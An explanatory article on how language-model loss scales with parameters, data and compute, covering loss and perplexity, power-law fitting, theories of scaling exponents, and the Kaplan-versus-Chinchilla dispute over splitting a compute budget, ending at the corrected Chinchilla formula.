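# How AI model capabilities change with more data and compute, and how laboratories forecast it

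## What is a scaling experiment, and what does it measure?

A scaling experiment is a series of training runs in which researchers build the same kind of AI model at several sizes and measure how performance changes with size. Its main practical use is to forecast how a much larger model will perform. The largest models cost so much that a laboratory can typically afford to train each of them only once, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) points out, so developers first train a set of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the larger size. This approach became standard after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the prediction error of language models falls along smooth curves over many orders of magnitude.

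### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer that Kaplan and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 50,257 entries and turned a collection of 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

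Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. Training runs the model over real text, compares its probabilities with the token that came next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already shows which token comes next. The number of parameters, N, is the usual measure of a model's size. The models in the 2020 experiments ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained two years later, had 70 billion.

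Pretraining is this process carried out over a very large body of data. It yields a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. Post-training is everything done to the base model afterwards. It includes training on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. Raschka (2026) proposes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts even more weight on pretraining. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods are ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large corpus. How much post-training adds is disputed, but the classic scaling experiment leaves it out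 and measures base models.

### Counting the computation

Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). For standard models a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The six comes from counting what happens at each parameter. A parameter multiplies an incoming number, and the product joins a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter for every token on the way forward through the model. Training then works backward from the error, and here each parameter takes part in two such multiply-and-add steps: one finds how the error would respond to a change in that parameter, and the other carries the error signal back to the layer before. The backward pass therefore costs four operations per parameter per token. Chinchilla's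 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens give 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula omits the computation models spend relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of text in view. Kaplan and colleagues dropped this term because it was a small fraction of the total for the models they studied. The formula also ignores post-training. Even so, when *Inverse Scaling* (2023) applied it to a family of Anthropic models, the results closely matched earlier published numbers. The formula also implies that, for a laboratory with a fixed compute budget C, a model with twice the parameters can train on only half the tokens.

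### Loss and perplexity

The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In Raschka's example, the model is given the first three words of "I really like chocolate", and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss on a whole text is the average loss over its tokens.

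If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223, with a mean of 0.7675. Raising e to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.15. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing each time among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1, while one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The average loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

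Logarithms are useful because they turn a product into a sum, and the probability of the whole passage is the product of the three probabilities, 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. They also connect prediction to compression. An ideal code needs about 3.3 bits to store a passage with a probability of 0.1, and fewer bits if the passage is more probable. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, which is why Pachocki treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

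No model can bring the loss on ordinary text down to zero, because many words could reasonably follow a phrase like "I really like", and even a perfect predictor would have to divide its probability among them. The loss that remains is called the irreducible loss. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, though they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

### What makes two losses comparable

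Researchers measure loss on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training. A model with enough parameters can memorise passages it has seen many times, and its loss on them would then be a poor measure of how it handles new text. The held-out data in the 2020 experiments was 660 million tokens, about 3 percent of the collection. It is harder to be sure that a text is new to a model trained on much of the web. To avoid this problem, Ivanov compared models from several developers in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* using only text that appeared after every model's training data ended.

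A loss also depends on the test set. Some text is easier to predict, so a loss of 1.5 on news articles and a loss of 1.5 on computer code don't indicate equal skill. *Paloma* (Bhagia, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 585 text domains, built to avoid assuming that a good fit to one kind of language extends to the others. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia as well as on text like the training data, the losses differed in level but fell in parallel as the models grew. Within one family of models, then, the ranking may stay the same on other text even though the losses differ.

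Differences between tokenizers can also make average losses misleading to compare. Suppose a second model gives the earlier three-token passage the same overall probability of 0.1, but its tokenizer cuts the passage into two tokens. The total loss is still 2.303, but the average per token rises from 0.7675 to 1.151 and the perplexity from 2.15 to 3.16, even though both models predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the discrepancy, and careful comparisons make this or a similar adjustment.

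In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its base models, all measured on one fixed held-out dataset from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). Using the same dataset makes the 13 losses comparable in one respect. But OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. Anthropic released its own curve in December, but it uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

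### The design of the experiment

A scaling experiment, like any controlled experiment, varies one quantity, keeps the rest of the recipe the same, and records the result. To isolate the effect of size, Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes on their full dataset. To isolate the effect of data, they trained one 36-layer design on subsets of different sizes, stopping each run when the test loss stopped falling. They also checked whether a single number could describe a model's size and found that it nearly could, since a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

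Keeping the recipe the same across model sizes means tuning each size with the same care, though the settings themselves may have to change. These settings, called hyperparameters, are chosen before training. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Settings that suit a large model may be poor for a small one, and a badly tuned small model puts its point in the wrong place on the graph. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of tuning by fitting curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and testing those curves on larger models. With 4 combinations of settings per size, no regular curve appeared. With 64, the curve was visible but imprecise, and only with 256 was it accurate. Small models were more sensitive to the settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of the combinations tried came close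 to the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

The curve that researchers then fit is usually a power law, a relation of the form

y = a × x^(−b)

where x might be the number of parameters and y the loss. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor, wherever on the curve one starts. In the 2020 results, each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95. Ten doublings, which make a model roughly a thousand times larger, would bring the loss down to about 60 percent of its starting value. On ordinary axes this curve drops steeply and then seems to go flat, which makes the later gains look negligible. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

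log y = log a − b × log x

and this is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. Hence the logarithmic axes in nearly every scaling paper, on which each equal step stands for multiplication by the same amount. The small runs fall on a line, and extending the line gives a forecast for the large run.

The line is straight only after one subtracts the irreducible loss from the measured loss. Nobody knows the irreducible loss in advance, so it has to be estimated as part of the fit, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that an error in it can distort the estimate of the slope. More fundamentally, the power law is a pattern that people found in the data, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) acknowledges that why the loss should follow one remains unclear. Without an explanation, the only real test of a fitted line is to train the larger model and compare its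 loss with the prediction.

In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) carried out the whole procedure in particle physics. They trained a model to classify jets, the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. The model has the same basic architecture as a language model, but takes particles instead of text tokens. They fitted a curve to 136 small runs, each the best of several with different settings, and then trained five larger models, the biggest with 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The curve predicted a loss of 0.7567 for the biggest model, and the measured loss was 0.7583. All five forecasts were within 1 percent of the measured loss.

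That is a good result, though less impressive than the percentage makes it look. The losses of the five large models differed by less than 4 percent, so guessing 0.77 for all of them would have missed by only about 2 percent. A more demanding test is the improvement from the smallest of the five to the largest. The curve predicted 0.024 and the actual improvement was 0.0276, so the forecast was about 13 percent too low. The fit also barely constrained the irreducible loss, since values from 0 to about 0.2 fit the data equally well. A curve can evidently be useful for forecasting the next hundredfold increase in compute and still give little idea of the loss at which improvement would stop.

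### Three meanings of capability

When people say that a model's capability has grown, they may mean that its loss fell, that it did better on tasks, or that its score rose on an index that combines many tests. These measures don't always improve together.

Loss is the most convenient of the three for small experiments, because every token in the test set contributes to the measurement and even a weak model gets an informative score. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

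Scores on downstream tasks, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly, are closer to what users care about, but they can stay the same while the loss improves. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while one wrong answer stays at 0.5, the loss on the right answer falls from 1.61 to 0.92, yet a model that picks its most probable answer still gets the question wrong. Conversely, a capable model can have a very high loss. In an extreme case from Ivanov, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was.

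The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports scores of about 154 for Gemini 3 Pro and about 152 for GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, with overlapping margins of error. Ivanov compared ECI scores with loss for 19 models whose parameters are public and found a gain that loss alone would not have revealed. Among models whose base versions had equal loss, the ECI score rose by about 6.9 points for each year of later release.

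A time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of the evaluation group METR, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish a task of that length much sooner than a person would.

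## How does prediction error fall as models get more parameters, data and compute?

Prediction error falls roughly as a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two limits the model. The evidence for data came first. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of each dataset, using the best model size they found for each subset (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). In all four fields, error followed a power law in the amount of training data.

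The exponents (the b in the power law y = a × x^(−b)) ranged from about 0.066 for word-level language models to 0.309 for images, with translation at 0.128 and speech at 0.299. For speech, doubling the data cuts the error by 19 percent, and about ten times the data halves it. For word-level language models, doubling the data cuts the error by only about 4 percent, and halving it would take nearly 40,000 times as much data. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so error fell far more slowly with added data than expected, and slowest for word-level language models.

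A better network design lowered the whole curve without making it noticeably steeper. Replacing one optimiser (the rule that updates the parameters) with another lowered the loss of a character-level language model by about 5 percent and left the slope almost unchanged. Image models did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 images per class, so the power law began only above that amount of data. Hestness and colleagues expected the power law to end where irreducible error takes over, but none of their real tasks reached that point.

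*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) pointed out that these results did not provide a way to predict the error of a particular model trained on a particular amount of data.

### The three laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues measured the effect of all three quantities on transformers, the network design behind most current language models. Their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and they fitted one formula to each quantity:

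L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here C is measured in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no fundamental meaning. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3.

| Quantity | Exponent | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Increase needed to halve the loss |
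|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 11% | about 1 million times |

The compute figure comes from 10^(−0.05) = 0.89. Each further tenfold increase reduces the remaining loss by another 11 percent, so a thousandfold increase cuts it by 29 percent. Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute must be split between a bigger model and more training, so neither can grow as fast as compute itself. The formula assumes the best possible split. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to choose that split later needed correcting.

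"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that a network's shape hardly affected its prediction error, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. This result depended on leaving embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of the parameter count. When they were included, depth seemed to matter a good deal. The kind of network mattered more than its proportions. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, matched transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

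### The floor under the curve

All three formulas predict that loss approaches zero as parameters, data or compute grow, which can't be right because text is partly unpredictable. Kaplan and colleagues found that their formulas contradict each other well before loss reaches zero. At about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the compute law begins to predict a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at a loss of about 1.7, which they conjectured might be roughly the irreducible loss of text. They also warned that the crossing could move by a factor of ten either way. Chinchilla's training run, in 2022, used about two thirds of the compute at the crossing. But the crossing is weak evidence for a performance ceiling, because it depended on their finding that data should grow much more slowly than model size, which later needed correction.

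The usual remedy is to add the irreducible loss to the formula as a constant, E:

L = E + A × N^(−α)

The constant that sets a floor on the loss may make hardly any difference over the range of the small runs. Suppose the loss falls from 4.0 to 2.83 as compute grows a thousandfold. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 passes through both points, and so does a curve with a floor of 1.7 and an exponent of 0.103. Between those points the curves never differ by more than about 0.05. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the loss varies by about 0.02 with the random seed alone. After another thousandfold increase in compute, the pure power law gives a loss of 2.00 and the curve with a floor gives 2.26. After one more, they give 1.42 and 1.97, which puts the pure power law below the other curve's floor.

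Adding the floor doubled the exponent in this example, which is realistic. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the irreducible loss can easily make exponents look less than half their true size. Exponents from different formulas are therefore not comparable. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a parameter exponent of about 0.35 for the Chinchilla models, nearly five times the 2020 figure of 0.076, but the 0.35 describes only the part of the loss above the floor.

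### Fitting a curve and testing it

Researchers fit a curve by finding the constants that bring it closest to the results of small runs, usually by minimising the squared error. They then test the curve on larger runs. *RoboJEPA* (2026), which concerns a model that predicts what a robot's camera will see next, fitted a curve to 47 saved states of models with 22 million to 2 billion parameters and tested it on 33 saved states of models with 4 and 8 billion.

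Formulas that fit small training runs equally well can differ in how accurately they predict held-out runs. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared several formulas on a language model with about a billion parameters, trained on increasing amounts of data. On the held-out points, a pure power law was off by about 1.7 percent. Adding a constant reduced the error to about 0.17 percent.

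Is a power law even the right family of curves? Barkeshli and colleagues tried the obvious alternative, an exponential decay toward a floor. When they varied the data, the squared error of the power law was 50 to 100 times smaller, and when they varied the parameters it was 5 to 100 times smaller in all cases but one. They are more critical of the popular formula that covers parameters and data together:

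L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In their experiments, it often fitted much worse than separate curves for each quantity, and they see no strong theoretical basis for it. They prefer to train a small neural network to estimate the loss for any combination of N and D. The network was more accurate for combinations they had not measured, but there is little reason to trust such a flexible network far outside the measured range.

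Most methods also return a single best curve with no range around it. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats this as a basic limitation, because the extrapolations are inherently uncertain. The two curves in the example above nearly coincide over the small runs, so a range would represent the uncertainty better than either curve alone.

### Curves that bend

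Some curves change slope partway. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for them, which with a single break is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The floor is a, and the slope changes at d. Far below d, the last bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. The exponent becomes c₀ + c₁ far above d, and a small f makes the change abrupt. If c₀ + c₁ is negative, the error rises beyond the break. With a second break, the formula can describe double descent, in which performance worsens with scale for a while before improving again.

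On a public benchmark of scaling curves, this formula gave the best extrapolation for 69 percent of the vision tasks and 75 percent of the language tasks, compared with 14 and 10 percent for the runners-up. Its extra constants matter most for task scores, and most of the benchmark's tasks measured error rates on tests. For the loss of the billion-parameter language model, the formula's extrapolation error was 0.10 percent, only slightly below the 0.17 percent of a power law with a floor. For a much smaller language model, the simpler formula did better.

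A curve fitted to small training runs can be badly misleading. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to do four-digit addition on 144 to 1,008 examples, and found that the error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 examples. They could forecast the rest of the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. From smaller runs alone, a forecaster would have expected slow progress. Noise was only partly responsible, since the fit still needed points from 415 examples or more in a simulation without noise. No known method of curve fitting can reveal a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the largest run.

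Other bends are artefacts. When Hestness and colleagues trained language models on larger datasets, the error drifted above the fitted line, but larger batches and higher learning rates closed much of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues saw a lump in their compute curve where the best network changed from one layer to two, and they dropped the one-layer networks from the fit. Forecasters have to decide which bends to model and which to remove, and they may not be able to tell from small runs alone.

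### Why is the fall so regular?

A theory of scaling laws has to explain why the curve is a power law and also why the exponent has the value it does. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the number of independent ways, d, in which the data vary that matter for the task. They picture the data as a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, which the model divides into cells of width s, with a simple linear approximation in each. The number of cells grows as s^(−d), and so must the number of parameters. The error of a linear approximation to a smooth function shrinks as s², and the loss above its floor goes as the square of that error, or s⁴. Writing s in terms of N gives

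L ∝ N^(−4/d)

Halving the width of the cells takes four times as many parameters in two dimensions, but 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as many in 50 dimensions. With high-dimensional data, models would therefore improve slowly but keep improving over a huge range of sizes, and different architectures trained on the same data would have similar slopes.

The prediction was accurate in experiments where small networks learned to imitate random networks with a known number of inputs. It was much less accurate for language, where an exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90. This result doesn't refute their argument, which implies only that the exponent should be at least about 4/d. But the exponent of 0.35 from the formula with a floor would imply about 11 dimensions, which is even further from the measurement.

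Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, restrict this argument to cases where the quantity being increased is the bottleneck. If a network is already very wide for its dataset, widening it further mainly removes random variation, and the gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/width, whatever the data look like. They demonstrated both kinds of scaling, for data and for model size, in controlled models. According to *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), it remains unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

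*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. It assumes that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge, or skills, which a model either has or lacks, and that the model learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose the k-th skill matters for a share of the text proportional to k^(−(1+α)). A model with the first n skills still predicts badly wherever it needs one of the others, and their combined share is proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, so the loss above its floor falls as N^(−α). The loss falls smoothly even though the model learns each skill suddenly, because the loss averages over thousands of them.

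Michaud and colleagues saw this pattern in an artificial task with 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. Each subtask was learned abruptly, while the overall loss followed a smooth power law. In Pythia, a family of open language models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that the tokens that improved at several sizes depend on many skills at once, which is plausible but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Later work cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) supports the idea of hidden jumps, since splitting a language model's loss by groups of examples revealed breakthroughs that were not visible in the average.

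The theory's numerical predictions fit less well. If a model must see each skill a minimum number of times to learn it, the data exponent should be α/(1+α), where α is the parameter exponent. The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.071, but the measured value was 0.095. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory can predict the parameter exponent accurately but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps.

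Liu, Liu and Gore look instead at how a network stores information. A language model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. It may have 50,000 tokens but only a few thousand dimensions, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. When one token or concept is active, the overlaps produce small false signals for others. If many directions are spread as evenly as possible, the square of the typical overlap is about 1/m. The resulting loss also falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

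In their simplified model, this held for a wide range of feature frequencies. When they suppressed the overlap, the model ignored rare features, and the loss again depended on how frequent those features were, as in the skills theory. They then fitted the losses of four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and got an exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. This supports their theory, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the overlap was measured in the model's output layer, which does not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A stronger test would change the width or the feature statistics and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

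### What the 2026 tests found

Many of these theories trace the power law in the loss to a power law in the data, such as in the frequencies of skills. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points. These walks contain no power laws, but the loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. The type of data did affect the parameter exponent, which changed steadily when they replaced real text with output from simpler and simpler language models. The data exponent stayed near 0.5.

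The most precise prediction so far comes from Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. Their argument concerns how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√P, and a model cannot learn from anything weaker. The usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Longer context also reduces the uncertainty about the next token, and the part above the floor falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

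L − E ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

Both β and γ are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them for a set of simple stories and for Wikipedia articles, and the slopes predicted from these values closely matched those of models trained from scratch, with nothing adjusted to fit. However, they had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models because counting every long context is infeasible, though three different architectures gave consistent values. The theory also covers only cases where data is scarce but model size and compute are not.

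Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue for nearly the opposite view, that data hardly affect the exponents. Their formula is

L = c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/width + c₃/depth + E

The first term reflects how learning slows as a model's predictions become confident, the second comes from superposition, and the third comes from layers averaging out one another's errors. Better data or a better architecture would change the coefficients but not the exponents. With the best choice of model shape and data, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−1/6), so ten times the compute cuts it by 32 percent. For a model with a loss of 2.5 and a floor of 1.7, that tenfold increase lowers the total loss by about 10 percent, much as the 2020 law would. The next tenfold increase lowers it by only 8 percent.

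The formula fits the published losses of three model families, Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer, which is encouraging but not decisive. Two analyses of the Chinchilla runs gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, and if the same experiments allow both, agreement with 1/3 is not a strong test of the theory. The shifting exponent that Barkeshli and colleagues found also counts against the theory, though their networks were small and Liu and Gore claim accuracy only for large, well-trained ones. Cagnetta and colleagues may not contradict the theory, since they studied scarce data and Liu and Gore assume a steady supply of new text. The disagreement matters in practice because better data could make the curve steeper if data set the exponent, but could only lower the curve otherwise.

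### Does any theory guarantee that the trend continues?

None of these theories guarantees that the power law will continue. Sharma and Kaplan expect it to end when a model starts to overfit a finite dataset or gets close to the floor, the error that no model can remove. They also raise the possibility that data have further, very thin dimensions that only huge models could resolve, in which case the slope would change without warning. The skills theory gives a steady power law only if the frequencies of skills that no model has yet learned follow the same pattern as those of more common skills. Superposition explains the gains from width, but Liu, Liu and Gore suspect that this kind of scaling is near its limit because adding width has become inefficient. They note that beyond about 70 billion parameters developers seem to have added mostly depth, which their 2025 theory did not cover. None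 of these theories predicts the floor for ordinary text, so it has to be estimated from the same fitted curves that it is supposed to correct.

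## How should a compute budget be split between model size and data, and what if data runs short?

To get the lowest loss from a given compute budget, developers should increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion as the budget grows. Training compute (C) is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A fixed budget therefore allows a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on a lot, and the lowest loss lies somewhere in between. In 2020, however, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows much faster than the best amount of data, as C^0.73 compared with C^0.27. By that estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute would make its model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times the data. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were each trained on 300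 billion tokens. The 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on only 270 billion.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that both exponents were close to 0.5. With ten times the compute, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. For a thousandfold increase in compute, model size should grow by a factor of about 155 and data by 6.5 under the 2020 rule, but both should grow by a factor of about 32 under the 2022 rule.

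### Three ways to find the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways.

One method compared the loss curves of training runs. Each size of model was trained for four different lengths of time, and the curves were used to find which run had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. The best model size and the best amount of data both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

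In another method, the researchers set nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, trained models of many sizes at each, and plotted final loss against model size. Each curve was U-shaped, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little text. A line fitted through the lowest points of the nine curves showed the best model size growing as compute to the power 0.49, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.51.

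The remaining method took all the final losses and fitted the joint formula for parameters and data that Barkeshli and colleagues later criticised:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Above the irreducible loss E, A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite model, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having finite data. To find the best split, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. The result is

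α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

If the exponents α and β are equal, the best split makes the two avoidable parts of the loss equal. The best model size grows with compute C as C^(β/(α+β)), which is C^0.5 when the exponents are equal. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, the best model size grew as C^0.46 and the best amount of data as C^0.54.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

All three estimates implied that Gopher was much too large for the compute used to train it. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Forecasters had predicted that the best score in June 2023, more than a year later, would be 63.4 percent. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks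 from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent to Gopher's 54.4 percent. Chinchilla also needed much less compute to run.

The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla used a newer optimiser and a slightly different tokenizer, and there were only two large runs to compare. Chinchilla also had lower loss on standard collections of text, but Hoffmann and colleagues gave this less weight because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages. They also noticed that the best model size grew slightly more slowly at high compute than a power law would predict, so even their rule may give models that are too large.

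### Why the 2020 estimate was too high

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so their shorter runs ended before the learning rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found that it accounted for little of the difference. They reproduced the 2020 procedure and then corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

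| Procedure | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 procedure | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and other settings for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The copy's exponent starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88. They lowered it to 0.73 by correcting for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.

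The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute of the largest models by about 10 percent and that of the smallest by about 90 percent, which distorted the slope. Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 procedure it lasted for about 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size, which was longer than the smallest models should have trained in total. Because small models needed extra tokens to finish warm-up, they appeared to need a lot of data, and the best amount of data therefore seemed to grow slowly with compute. The batches were also so large that small models received only a few hundred updates.

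Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by calculation. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and simulated models in the size range of the 2020 study. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Embeddings matter at this scale because a typical model with 10 million other parameters has about 10 million embedding parameters. When Pearce and Song trained five very small models, the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without. Leaving embeddings out had made the 2020 curves tidier, but it also led to the wrong advice on model size.

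*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the older explanation that the discrepancy arose because Kaplan and colleagues relied on early, unfinished training. This is close to the account that Porian and colleagues tested. Porian and colleagues' models had at most 901 million parameters, but their corrected curve, extended to Chinchilla's compute, gave a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's.

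When Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 procedure, they got the wrong exponent even though a power law explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than after all the corrections. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the exponent is right, because an error that grows steadily toward the smaller runs changes the slope of the fitted line without scattering the points.

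### Correcting the Chinchilla formula

The formula in the 2022 paper also had a mistake. It recommended about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's other two methods recommended about 20, roughly the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and fitted the formula again.

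Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. A range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs. It came out too narrow because the program that fitted the constants averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also rounded the fitted value of β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raised the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

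The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

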